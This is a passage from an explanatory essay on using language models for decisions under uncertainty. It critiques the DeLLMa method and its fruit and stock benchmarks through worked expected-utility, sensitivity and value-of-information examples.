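Liu and colleagues checked the rankings against their own judgments. They looked at pairs of outcomes in random order, without seeing the model's preference, and marked which outcome was better or that they were uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with them 70.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 69.6% and Claude 3 65.3%. Two of the annotators agreed with each other 77.5% of the time.

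Guessing between two outcomes would give about 50% agreement, so GPT-4's 70.4% was about 20 points above chance and the annotators' 77.5% was 27.5 points above it. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the two figures as on par. If we ignore the "uncertain" option and assume that everyone's errors are independent, these agreement rates imply that each annotator was right about 87% of the time and GPT-4 about 77% of the time.

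The annotators were researchers, not farmers, so their preferences about fruit markets are a weak standard. The farming problems allow a better one. If the states contained actual prices and yields, a program could calculate which outcome earned more and count the model's mistakes. Agreement on which outcome is better also doesn't measure how much better it is, and the rank-reversal example went wrong even though every comparison in it was correct.

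### Inferring values from choices

People reveal their values when they choose under uncertainty. Suppose the farmer's records show that they buy the $300 water contract whenever the forecast chance of drought is above 40%. The decision threshold was p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), and solving it for the ratio of the two costs gives

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − p*) / p* = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

The farmer therefore acts as if being without water in a drought were 1.5 times as bad as buying water needlessly. In dollars it is only two-thirds as bad, since a needless contract costs $300 and going without one in a drought loses $500 − $300 = $200. The farmer may be especially afraid of a bad year, or drought may also damage the trees, which the $500 leaves out. We can't tell which from the records, but they do show that the formula is missing something.

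We can learn more from these choices than from a ranking of guaranteed outcomes. When the farmer accepts a 60% chance of wasting $300 to avoid a 40% chance of a worse loss, the probabilities give us a scale for comparing the two losses.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this idea to language models making medical diagnoses. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a decision: to diagnose the condition, to rule it out, or to defer. If the stated probability is p, the expected costs of the three decisions are (1 − p) × c_FP, p × c_FN and c_defer. Models don't always choose the cheapest one, so the researchers assumed

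P(decision) = e^(−expected cost of the decision) / sum of e^(−expected cost) over all three

and searched for the costs that made the observed decisions most probable. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with expected costs in place of scores. The method identifies only the ratios between costs, since a model that is twice as sensitive to costs makes the same choices as one whose costs are all twice as large.

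The models were also asked directly what costs they would use. The table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs predicts correctly, across problems involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
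| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The researchers fitted the inferred utilities to these same decisions, which gives them an advantage over the reported ones. Even so, the reported utilities matched the decisions poorly and often overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Asking a model to state its utilities is therefore a poor way to find the utilities its direct choices reflect.

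The values inferred from a model's decisions depend on the beliefs used in the calculation. Suppose a model refers patients once its stated probability reaches 20%, but acts as if the real chance were 10%. The inferred ratio is then 4 to 1 when it should be 9 to 1. Yamin and colleagues added random errors of about 10% to the stated probabilities and found that the typical ratio changed by at most 2.5%. A consistent bias would not cancel out the way random errors largely do. The inferred values also changed with the prompt. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less often, as if deferring had become less desirable.

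The triage study by Yamin and colleagues used the same method on 18 configurations of newer models. When the prompt set no priorities, the models treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary visit. How much worse depended on the model and even on how much reasoning it did. For each configuration, a single ratio of the two errors' severity generally explained 80% to 100% of its decisions. Another test, *AcuityBench* (2026), also found large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the fewest urgent cases but exaggerated the urgency of many others, while GPT-5-mini exaggerated urgency the least but missed more urgent cases.

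In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues then told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to a false alarm, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed these ratios closely across most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini with little reasoning barely adjusted at all. An expected-utility calculation avoids this problem because a program applies the ratio exactly to the stated probability.

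Inferring values from a model's choices gives the model's values, which may be quite different from the user's. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, though its answer to a direct question might well contradict this. Few farmers would want that kind of judgment hidden in their calculation. It makes more sense to infer values from the farmer's own choices, or to ask the farmer.

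### Attitudes to risk

A farmer who values outcomes by price times yield counts every dollar equally, and so is neutral about risk. To this farmer, a sure $50,000 is as good as an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. Most people would prefer the sure amount, especially if they could lose the farm in a bad year.

Diminishing marginal utility, the usual reason for buying insurance, can represent this preference. A common choice of utility is the logarithm of total wealth. Suppose a farmer has only $1,000 apart from this year's income and must choose between the earlier actions A and B. In thousands of dollars, the expected utilities are

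A: (ln 11 + ln 10 + ln 9) / 3 = 2.30

B: (ln 101 + ln 2 + ln 1) / 3 = 1.77

This farmer should choose A, although B pays far more on average. A farmer with the same utility function but $1 million in savings should choose B, because losing a few thousand dollars would hardly matter.

Rank scores also favoured A, but they don't measure risk aversion. If B's best payoff rises from $100,000 to $1 million, its expected utility for the poorer farmer rises to 2.53 and B becomes the better choice, but the rank scores remain 4 and 3.

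The farmer can find their utility function by answering a few questions about gambles. They first assign $0 a utility of 0 and $100,000 a utility of 1. If they find a guaranteed $30,000 as good as an even chance of $0 or $100,000, then $30,000 has a utility of 0.5. They could then name the guaranteed amount that is as good as an even chance of $0 or $30,000, and that amount has a utility of 0.25. A program can draw a curve through these points and use it to convert the income in each state into a utility.

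The model's own attitude to risk should not enter the calculation, but it may affect DeLLMa's rankings. In one farming example, GPT-4 wrote that it had ranked some outcomes lower because of their "higher risk and potential for loss". In the stock problem, it ranked an outcome with a major shock first and mentioned "higher risk but potentially higher reward". Both remarks are out of place because the outcome is certain once the state is given. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs Under Uncertain Context* proposes ways to measure a model's risk preference, its aversion to losses and its tendency to distort probabilities. Such measurements could show how far a model's attitude differs from the farmer's, but the two don't need to match if the farmer supplies a utility curve.

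## Computing the ranking and testing how firmly it stands

Once each state has a probability and each state-action pair has a utility, a program can rank the actions by expected utility. It can calculate each action's expected utility exactly, by adding up probability times utility over all the states, or estimate it from a random sample of states.

The exact sum is manageable even with DeLLMa's 43 million farming states, because most of them differ only in ways that don't affect the crop being evaluated. If the utility of planting avocados is price times yield, the price of lemons makes no difference to it. With three possible values for the avocado price and three for the yield, there are only nine combinations to add up.

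### Planting avocados or leasing the land

DeLLMa's map turns the avocado labels that Liu and colleagues published into probabilities of 5/11 for a higher price, 4/11 for no change and 2/11 for a lower price. For yield, the probabilities are 2/11 for an increase, 4/11 for no change and 5/11 for a decrease.

The labels don't say how large the changes are, so suppose that each is 20%. Suppose also that the farmer could lease the land to a neighbour for $6,900 an acre. The example ignores growing costs. At the current price and yield, avocados bring in $6,974 an acre. If price and yield are independent, the nine combinations have these probabilities and revenues:

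| | Yield up 20% | Same yield | Yield down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price up 20% | 10/121: $10,043 | 20/121: $8,369 | 25/121: $6,695 |
| Same price | 8/121: $8,369 | 16/121: $6,974 | 20/121: $5,579 |
| Price down 20% | 4/121: $6,695 | 8/121: $5,579 | 10/121: $4,463 |

Multiplying each revenue by its probability and adding the results gives $6,953. Independence also allows a shortcut, which is to multiply the average price by the average yield:

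- average price: $2,430 × (1 + 0.2 × 5/11 − 0.2 × 2/11) = $2,563
- average yield: 2.87 × (1 + 0.2 × 2/11 − 0.2 × 5/11) = 2.713 tons
- expected revenue: $2,563 × 2.713 = $6,953

Planting therefore beats leasing by $53 an acre.

### Estimating from a sample

DeLLMa can't use the exact sum, because its utilities come from the model's rankings of whole states and no model could rank 43 million of them. It draws a sample S of states from the forecast and averages their utilities:

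EU(a) ≈ (1/|S|) × Σ U(state, a)

The probabilities drop out of the formula because likely states turn up in the sample more often.

Sampling adds noise to the ranking. In the avocado example, revenue has a standard deviation of about $1,489 an acre. DeLLMa uses 64 states for each action, and an average over that many has a standard error of $1,489/√64 = $186, more than three times the gap between planting and leasing. About 39% of runs would wrongly put leasing first. Putting planting first in 97.5% of runs would take about 3,000 states. That takes little computation when a formula supplies the utilities, but DeLLMa needs model calls. In a problem with four crops, going from 16 to 64 states per crop raised the number of calls from 3 to 10.

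A program can often reduce the noise by testing every action in the same sampled states. What matters for the ranking is the difference between two actions, and with n states its variance is

Var(difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance is zero if each action is evaluated on a separate sample of states, but if both share a sample and tend to do well in the same states, it is positive and the variance falls.

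The water contract costs $300 an acre and saves $500 in a drought. DeLLMa's map gives drought a probability of 50%, so the contract loses $50 an acre on average. Suppose a program estimates this difference by simulating 64 seasons with the contract and another 64 without it, with drought independent of the price and yield changes above. One set may happen to contain more seasons with high avocado prices, and the standard error of the difference is $265. If the program uses the same 64 seasons for both options, the avocado revenue cancels out, leaving a gain of $200 in each drought and a loss of $300 in each other season. The standard error falls to $31. Separate samples would need about 72 times as many seasons to match that.

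Sharing states doesn't always help. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, a paper on this technique in simulation, notes that it works well with many kinds of model but has a proven benefit for only a fairly limited class. The paper stresses monotonicity, which roughly means that a change in an input always moves the result in the same direction. In the earlier example, grapes earned $6,000 in a drought and $3,000 otherwise, while avocados earned $4,000 and $7,000. Drought helps grapes and hurts avocados, so sharing 64 states raises the standard error of the difference from $260 to $367.

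If each crop's revenue depends only on its own price and yield, and all the prices and yields are independent, the covariance is zero and sharing states changes nothing. Any benefit in DeLLMa must come from factors that affect how the model ranks several crops, such as the climate. Sharing states can't help with the lease either, because its value is $6,900 in every state.

### When price and yield move in opposite directions

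The $6,953 depends on independence. Suppose instead that the price rises exactly when the yield falls, and falls exactly when the yield rises. The labels allow this, because a higher price and a lower yield both have a probability of 5/11. Only three states remain:

| State | Probability | Revenue per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Price up, yield down | 5/11 | $6,695 |
| No change | 4/11 | $6,974 |
| Price down, yield up | 2/11 | $6,695 |

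Expected revenue is 7/11 × $6,695 + 4/11 × $6,974 = $6,797, so leasing is now better by $103 an acre. The labels and the separate probabilities for price and yield are the same as before. Revenue is lower because a 20% rise and a 20% fall don't cancel out (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), and because seasons with both a high price and a high yield have disappeared.

Some dependence of this kind is plausible because scarcity raises prices. *Managing Risk in Farming*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, explains that buyers bid up the price after a poor harvest because demand for food changes little from year to year. A single farm's yield has no noticeable effect on the market, but a drought that hits one farm usually hits its neighbours too. A farmer in a major producing area who has a bad harvest can therefore expect a higher price.

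Even an imperfect correlation can change the decision. In this example, each 0.1 of negative correlation lowers expected revenue by about $16, so leasing becomes the better choice once the correlation is below −0.34. For corn, the USDA Economic Research Service's *Economic Aspects of Revenue-Based Commodity Support* estimates a correlation of −0.68 between yields in Logan County, Illinois, and the national price, which means the farmer should lease. The estimate for Barnes County, North Dakota, far from the main corn areas, is −0.21, at which the farmer should plant. Yet it is common to assume one correlation for a whole region. According to Ramsey, Goodwin and Ghosh (2019), in *How High the Hedge*, the rules for US crop revenue insurance assume that the dependence is the same in every county of a state.

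Corn is a poor guide to the price of Californian avocados, which compete with large imports. *Economic Impacts of California Avocado Commission* cites an estimate that 1% more total supply lowers the avocado price by about 4%. If 1% less supply raises the price by the same amount, losing 20% of California's crop would raise the price by 20% if California supplied a quarter of the market, but by only 8% if it supplied a tenth. Extra imports would make both price rises smaller.

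According to USDA NASS's *Pacific Region Noncitrus Fruit & Nut* (2023), California's avocado yield fell by 27% in 2021 while the price rose by 11%, but in 2022 both rose, the yield by 2% and the price by 45%. A companion report, USDA NASS's *Pacific Region* (2023), mentions that many growers harvested early in 2022 to take advantage of a shortage of imports and higher prices, so much of that year's price increase probably had little to do with California's own harvest. Two changes are far too few to estimate a correlation, but the farmer could use more years of the same statistics, or ask the model for a separate price distribution for each yield.

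### Other assumptions to vary

Dependence is only one of the assumptions behind the ranking. In the textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) recommend starting with a simple analysis, then using sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and recalculating) to find out which inputs affect the choice. They recommend refining those inputs next, until further refinement is no longer worth the effort.

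The table does this for the size of the changes and for the label map, with the earlier doubling map as the alternative. The last column assumes, as before, that price and yield always move in opposite directions.

| Assumptions | Revenue if independent | Revenue if opposite |
|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa's map, changes of 20% | $6,953 (plant) | $6,797 (lease) |
| Doubling map, changes of 20% | $6,893 (lease) | $6,781 (lease) |
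| DeLLMa's map, changes of 10% | $6,969 (plant) | $6,930 (plant) |
| DeLLMa's map, changes of 40% | $6,891 (lease) | $6,264 (lease) |
| DeLLMa's map, price changes of 40%, yield changes of 20% | $7,313 (plant) | $6,999 (plant) |

The doubling map gives the labels more weight, which under independence is enough to put leasing ahead by $7. The assumed size of the changes matters even more. If price and yield change by the same percentage, planting wins for changes of up to about 38% under independence, but only up to about 13% if they move in opposite directions. If prices swing twice as widely as yields, planting wins in both cases, because GPT-4 rated a price rise more likely than a fall and the rise is now large enough to outweigh a poor harvest. The actual price rise in 2022 was 45%, which is outside the 20% range. The farmer could not have used the label "increase: likely" to choose the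 right row, because it does not specify the size of the increase.

Another useful check is to find the break-even value of each input, where the two actions tie. Under independence with changes of 20%:

- **The rent.** Leasing wins at any rent above $6,953 an acre. The neighbour would only have to offer 0.8% more.
- **The chance of a higher price.** Leasing wins if this falls from 45% to 43% and the chance of a lower price rises by the same amount. A language model's probabilities are not accurate to two percentage points.
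- **The current yield.** Leasing wins if the average is 2.84 tons an acre instead of 2.87. The 2023 statistics give the 2021 yield as 2.90, so the figure in DeLLMa's prompt was already off by this much in the other direction.

The farmer's attitude to risk can also determine the best choice, because the rent is certain while avocado revenue varies widely. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a farmer with ten acres and less than about $135,000 in other wealth should lease, even under independence.

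The ranking of avocados over apples is much more secure. Apples bring in $4,636 an acre at current figures (19,000 pounds at $0.244), and GPT-4's labels for them give an expected revenue of $4,635 under independence, $2,319 less than avocados. Giving apples the best possible labels for both price and yield raises their expected revenue to only $5,867, and giving avocados the worst possible labels lowers theirs to $5,340. Only the two changes together put apples ahead. With avocado revenue unchanged, the price of apples would have to rise by 50% for apples to catch up.

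Avocados also earned more per acre than apples in each year from 2020 to 2022, according to USDA NASS. The ranking assumes that growing costs don't matter, and it could most easily reverse if that assumption is wrong. If avocados cost at least $2,319 an acre more to grow than apples, the farmer should plant apples.

### The value of information

Break-even values show how easily the choice could change, but not how much the farmer would gain by finding out more. That gain is the value of information. Its upper limit is the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the true state before choosing.

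value of perfect information = E[utility of the best action in each state] − expected utility of the best action now

Under independence, the farmer would plant without further information. If they knew next year's price and yield, they would switch to leasing whenever revenue was going to be below $6,900. The nine-state table has three such amounts: $6,695, $5,579 and $4,463. Switching would gain $205, $1,321 and $2,437 respectively:

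29/121 × $205 + 28/121 × $1,321 + 10/121 × $2,437 = $556 an acre

No forecast of price and yield can be worth more than this, and an imperfect one is worth less. *Value of Information*, a set of lecture notes by van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), gives the example of an investor choosing between two shares and a savings account. An expert who always predicted the market correctly would be worth up to $420 to the investor, while one who correctly predicts 80% of rises, 70% of flat markets and 60% of falls would be worth up to $242.

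Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, use the same calculation to rank uncertain inputs by importance. They describe a choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste, where one concern is that erosion might expose the waste within a million years. An uncertain geological factor can greatly affect the probability of exposure without changing which site is best, so further research should focus on the factors that could change the choice.

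For the farmer, knowing only next year's price would be worth $407 an acre, and knowing only the yield $462. These add up to more than the $556 that knowing both would be worth, because either one alone would often be enough to avoid a bad season. Straub and colleagues point out that in other problems, knowing several inputs together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values.

The chance that information would change a decision is a poor measure of the information's value. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticized earlier medical measures for considering this chance but not how much is at stake. If avocado prices and yields always move in opposite directions, the farmer leases. Perfect information would change that choice in 36% of seasons, but it would gain only $74 an acre each time, or $27 averaged over all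 seasons. In the choice between avocados and apples, if prices and yields are independent, perfect information would change the decision in only 6% of seasons but would be worth more, about $61 an acre on average.

Straub and colleagues separate inherent randomness, which a decision maker can't reduce, from gaps in knowledge, which research might fill. The farmer can't find out next year's avocado price, but could research how closely price and yield have moved together in the past. Suppose the farmer thinks it equally likely that they are independent and that they always move in opposite directions. Planting then has an expected revenue of $6,875, so the farmer leases. There is a 50% chance of learning that price and yield are independent, which would change the decision and gain $53 an acre. For ten acres, the research is therefore worth at most about $267. That might justify an evening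 with the official statistics, but probably not hiring a consultant.

### What to tell the farmer

DeLLMa returns only the best action. It would answer "avocados" whether someone was choosing between avocados and apples or between avocados and the lease. But almost no change to the forecast would reverse the first ranking, while a two-point change in one probability would reverse the second. The output should therefore include the gap between the best two actions and the assumptions that would reverse their order.

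Avocados come out well ahead of apples unless they cost at least $2,319 an acre more to grow. The choice between planting and the lease is undecided, because planting is $53 ahead if price and yield are independent but $103 behind if they always move in opposite directions. The label map or the size of the changes can also reverse the order. A change to an input counts as small if it is no larger than the input's likely error. Two percentage points is well within the error of a model's forecast, while a 50% rise in the price of apples would be exceptional.

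The farmer doesn't have to keep analysing if the result is undecided. Under either of those two assumptions about price and yield, the wrong choice costs an average of at most about $100 an acre, so the farmer can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as preferring a guaranteed rent to a harvest that might fail. USDA NASS reported that in 2022 some Californian growers lost their entire avocado crop while others had their most profitable one in years.

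## Whether the method beats asking the model to choose

The farmer could instead ask the model directly which crop to plant. Listing states, eliciting probabilities and valuing outcomes takes far more work, which is easiest to justify if it leads to better choices. Liu and colleagues found that it led to much better choices in experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. But all their farming problems depend on the same harvest, and all their stock problems depend on the same month of share prices.

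### Seven fruits and seven stocks

The farming problems involve apples, avocados, grapes, grapefruit, lemons, peaches and pears. Liu and colleagues made a problem from every combination of two or more fruits, for a total of 120 (21 pairs, 35 sets of three, 35 of four, 21 of five, seven of six and one of all seven). The right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year, 2022.

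The stock problems have the same design, with shares in AMD, Disney, GameStop, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The model saw 24 monthly prices for each and had to choose one to buy on December 1, 2023 and sell on December 29.

The researchers compared DeLLMa with three forms of direct choice, mostly using GPT-4:

- **Single question.** The model reads the report or the prices and names an action.
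- **Majority vote.** The model answers the same question five times, with some randomness, and the most common answer wins.
- **Chain of reasoning.** The model lists the unknown factors, then judges how likely each one is, then decides. This resembles DeLLMa, but the model makes the final choice itself.

The table shows the percentage of the 120 problems that GPT-4 solved with each method. The figures come from *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that proposes a competing method. One version of DeLLMa uses every preference in the model's rankings, and the other uses only the top item.

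| Method | Fruits | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Single question | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| Chain of reasoning | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| DeLLMa, all pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| DeLLMa, top item only | 66.7% | 62.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 40%, by which they mean percentage points. In relative terms, DeLLMa more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy. For stocks, using only the top item scored 62.5% and using full rankings scored 61.7%. That is a difference of one problem out of 120, too small to need an explanation, though Liu and colleagues suggest that full rankings may add noise when prices are volatile.

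DeLLMa with GPT-4 also outperformed o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Given a single prompt per problem, o1-preview solved 33.3% of the fruit problems and 35.0% of the stock problems, barely more than random choice. DeLLMa's best scores with GPT-4 were 73.3% and 64.2%.

With four fruits to choose from, a single question took one call and 495 tokens, while DeLLMa with 64 states per fruit took ten calls and 20,639 tokens, about 42 times as many. DeLLMa still cost only $0.09 to $0.37 per decision, compared with $0.21 for o1-preview. Ten acres of avocados bring in about $70,000, so even a small improvement in the choice would easily pay for the computing.

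### What produced the gain

The forecasts contributed surprisingly little. In the trial in which Liu and colleagues gave every value the same probability, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each solved only two fewer fruit problems, and Claude 3 ten fewer. (The trial used 16 states per fruit instead of 64, which is probably why GPT-4 scored only 60.0% even with its own forecasts.)

Claude's result is odd. Its forecasts had the worst log loss of the three models, and worse than an even split, so replacing them with an even split should have helped. Either Claude's errors happened to favour the fruits that won, or the benchmark is too noisy to measure a forecast's value.

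Extra computing explains part of the gain, since accuracy rose steadily as the researchers went from 4 to 64 states per action. But it can't explain all of it, because a stripped-down DeLLMa that ranked a single batch of 50 outcomes did significantly better than the majority vote on the fruit problems. That version used about as much text as the majority vote and made one call instead of five.

Making the model think about uncertainty was not enough either. With the chain of reasoning, the model also listed unknown factors and judged their likelihood, often with the same kind of labels, but it solved only 38.3% of the fruit problems. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the published farming prompt for the chain of reasoning has the model judge how likely each factor is to occur "within a month". That phrase suits the stock problems but makes no sense for next year's harvest.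 DeLLMa's prompt refers to the next agricultural season instead.

That leaves the ranking step, in which the model compares particular crops in particular seasons. Liu and colleagues believe this step is what helps, because the model has to consider how conditions might change instead of echoing the tone of the market report. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation, but also with another. The ranking prompt repeats the market report, so the model's implicit forecast of the market can influence its rankings even when a program draws all states with equal probability. In that case, the equal-probability trial would show only that the explicit forecast added little to the implicit one.

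Multiplying price by yield would have produced different answers. If a rise and a fall of the same size are equally likely, this formula ranks grapefruit far ahead of apples, which the benchmark counts as wrong. DeLLMa therefore did well on such problems only because its rankings differed from a ranking by revenue. Removing the report from the ranking prompt and leaving only current prices and yields would show how much of the gain came from the model's own assessment of the market.

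### One harvest and one ranking

The 120 fruit problems are far from independent, because a single ranking of the seven fruits by 2022 revenue answers all of them. The best fruit can appear with any non-empty selection of the other six, so it is the right answer in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 problems. The second-best fruit is the right answer in 31 problems, and the next four in 15, 7, 3 and 1.

A method that places the best fruit first therefore scores 52.5% without ranking any of the others. If it guesses at random in the remaining 57 problems, its expected score is 68.6%, close to DeLLMa's 70.0%.

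Small errors near the top of the ranking can affect the score just as much. Suppose a method ranks all seven fruits correctly except that it swaps the best two. It is wrong on the 32 problems that include both, so it scores 88 out of 120, or 73.3%, which is also DeLLMa's best score. Such a method would still choose the wrong fruit for a farmer who could plant any of the seven.

The table converts the accuracies that Chen and colleagues list for each number of options into numbers of problems solved. The DeLLMa columns are for the version that uses all pairs.

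| Options | Problems | Random choice | Fruits: single question | Fruits: DeLLMa | Stocks: single question | Stocks: DeLLMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 13 | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 35 | 11.7 | 14 | 27 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 35 | 8.8 | 6 | 21 | 5 | 22 |
| 5 | 21 | 4.2 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 36.4 | 33 | 84 | 33 | 74 |

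The pairs are the least repetitive part of the benchmark, since each compares two items that no other pair compares. On pairs of stocks, DeLLMa beat a single question to GPT-4 by only 14 to 12. Its large overall lead comes from the bigger sets, where it usually picked the stock that rose most and GPT-4 on its own did not, and the benchmark counts that one difference dozens of times.

DeLLMa's lead on pairs of fruits is more convincing, at 19 to 13. But a real farmer is most likely to have all seven fruits to choose from, and DeLLMa picked the wrong one in that case. It also solved only one of the seven problems with six fruits.

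DeLLMa probably did better than a random ranking would, but the evidence is much weaker than the number of problems suggests. Someone who ranked the fruits at random would have about a 5.5% chance of scoring at least DeLLMa's 70.0%, and someone who ranked the stocks at random would have about an 11% chance of matching its 61.7%. The chance of doing both is about 0.6%. If the 120 problems were independent, the chance of scoring 70% by guessing would be practically zero. The researchers also tried several versions and settings, which weakens the evidence further.

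DeLLMa has to beat GPT-4 choosing on its own, which can do worse than random choice. GPT-4 solved none of the 29 problems with five or more fruits, although random choice would be expected to solve five or six. It must have kept choosing the same losing fruits. The figures in the prompt make grapefruit and lemons look attractive, and at least one of them appears in 28 of those 29 problems. Apples beat grapefruit in 2022, and according to the official statistics avocados beat apples, so grapefruit came third at best. A model that always chose grapefruit when it could would be right in at most 15 of the 63 problems that include it, but it would be right in all 63 in a year when grapefruit remained the best choice.

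Current revenue was a poor guide in 2022, so any method that gave it less weight could have done better. Liu and colleagues also measured the revenue from the chosen fruit as a share of the best available, and DeLLMa led on that measure too. This measure is better than accuracy because it penalizes a slightly worse choice less than a much worse one, but it depends on the same harvest.

One choice among seven fruits in each of ten harvests would be a better test than 120 selections from a single harvest. The payoff could also be more realistic, because the benchmark uses next year's revenue and most newly planted fruit trees take several years to bear a full crop.

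### Three choices that the benchmark counts as failures

Liu and colleagues publish three fruit problems that GPT-4 got wrong when asked directly and right with DeLLMa. They present all three as failures of reasoning about uncertainty. Only one of the direct answers was clearly a mistake given the information available to GPT-4 at the time.

| Choice | Current revenue per acre | GPT-4's direct choice | Better crop in 2022 |
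|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados or grapes | $6,974 or $6,283 | Grapes | Avocados |
| Apples or grapefruit | $4,636 or $11,119 | Grapefruit | Apples |
| Lemons or pears | $9,972 or $8,814 | Lemons | Pears |

When choosing between avocados and grapes, GPT-4 made the mistake of relying on the higher yield of grapes without multiplying it by their price. DeLLMa reached the right answer, but the explanation for its top-ranked outcome contains the opposite error. It favors avocados because their price per ton is much higher, with little consideration of their lower yield. It is also contradictory, first mentioning an increase in the avocado yield and then a decrease.

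The outcome was a poor one to rank first. It consists of planting avocados in a season when prices rise for both avocados and grapes, avocado yields fall, and grape yields stay the same. If each change is 20%, avocados bring in $6,695 in that season and grapes $7,540, so calculating the revenue would have served the farmer better than either answer.

In a choice between apples and grapefruit, GPT-4 multiplied price by yield, with an error of about $2, and chose grapefruit, which had 2.4 times the revenue. Liu and colleagues object that it assumed the high price of grapefruit would last, although a winter storm in Texas had just halved the crop there. That is a good reason to expect the price to fall somewhat, but if yields and apple revenue stayed the same, it would have to fall by 58%, from $24.33 to $10.14 a box, before apples earned as much.

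The prompt doesn't say what each crop costs to grow, which a sound analyst would want to know. Without that information, grapefruit was the better bet, but apples turned out better. DeLLMa gets credit for choosing apples, even though the outcome it ranked highest was implausible.

**Lemons or pears.** GPT-4 again calculated both revenues and chose the crop with the higher one, lemons. This decision was much closer, because a 12% fall in lemon revenue would put pears ahead. Part of its argument was weak. It noted that lemon production was at a five-year low and that prices had risen by 7%, and suggested that the trend might continue, but prices that rise after a small crop can just as easily fall when the crop recovers. An analyst might have called the choice a toss-up, or preferred pears after examining past prices, but would hardly have considered lemons a serious mistake.

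A method that followed the figures in the prompt would have avoided the first failure but not the other two. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because it scores decisions by their outcomes, and one harvest is too few for bad luck to average out.

Adding a column with price times yield to the prompt would also fix the arithmetic error, and is much simpler than using DeLLMa. Liu and colleagues did not test a prompt that included these revenues. Comparing it with DeLLMa would have shown how much of DeLLMa's advantage remains when the model doesn't have to multiply.

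### A rerun with GPT-4o and other successors

Chen and colleagues ran DeLLMa on the same 240 problems with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. They compared it with direct choice and with their own method, DecisionFlow. In DecisionFlow, the model describes each option by its attributes, weights them by importance, drops the least important and adds up the remaining scores. Some attributes contain forecasts, but the method doesn't average over possible states, so it isn't an expected-utility procedure in the usual sense.

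| Method with GPT-4o | Fruits | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| DeLLMa, all pairs | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DeLLMa, top item only | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| DecisionFlow | 76.7% | 64.7% |

With GPT-4o, DeLLMa lost its advantage on fruits, and only one of its two versions kept a small advantage on stocks. GPT-4o is unlikely to have been that much worse than GPT-4 at ranking harvests. The rerun may have differed from the original in some detail, or GPT-4o may have tended to choose a different fruit. In either case, DeLLMa's 70% result does not seem to hold for GPT-4o.

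DecisionFlow's scores are similarly suspect. The fruit result depends heavily on how many attributes the method keeps. Keeping the top three gave 76.7%, while keeping two gave 52.5%, one 45.8% and all of them 59.2%. Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the same 120 problems used for the main result. When one ranking determines every answer, comparing settings this way amounts to looking for the one that happens to favour the right fruit.

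Their results for small open models show the same weakness. Qwen2.5-7B solved 58.3% of the fruit problems when asked a single question, more than GPT-4, GPT-4o or o1-preview. It solved 16 of the 35 problems with four fruits, but six of the seven with six fruits and the one with all seven. A model that struggled with difficult choices would do worse with more options, so Qwen probably had a bias toward the winning fruit. DecisionFlow lowered its overall score to 55.0%.

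Small differences in these results mean little because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For GPT-4o's chain of reasoning on fruits, one table gives 56.7% and another gives 31.7%.

DeLLMa also has trouble with decisions that involve several steps. *PlanU* (2025) tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks into a target arrangement, in a version where moves can have unexpected results. On two-step puzzles, DeLLMa with Mistral-7B, a small open model, beat two methods that only prompt the model to reason, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew. In this test, DeLLMa had to choose a whole plan at once, so it could not adjust to the result of the first move. A farmer who can sell the water contract in spring or replant after a frost also faces a decision with several steps, and needs a plan that depends on later events.

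*LAMDA*, published in *Decision Analysis*, uses more of classical decision theory. It has the model turn a written description into an influence diagram, a chart of the decisions, uncertain facts and values, with arrows showing which depend on which. It then checks the diagram and has the model regenerate any faulty parts. On a new set of typical decision problems under risk, this method led to better choices than the same kind of model made on its own, either directly or by reasoning step by step.

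The diagram also avoids DeLLMa's assumption of independence, since an arrow from drought to avocado yield would make the program use a different yield forecast when there is a drought. The LAMDA researchers applied their method to discussions among disease control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. They expect people to review and correct the diagrams.

### Where direct choice has caught up

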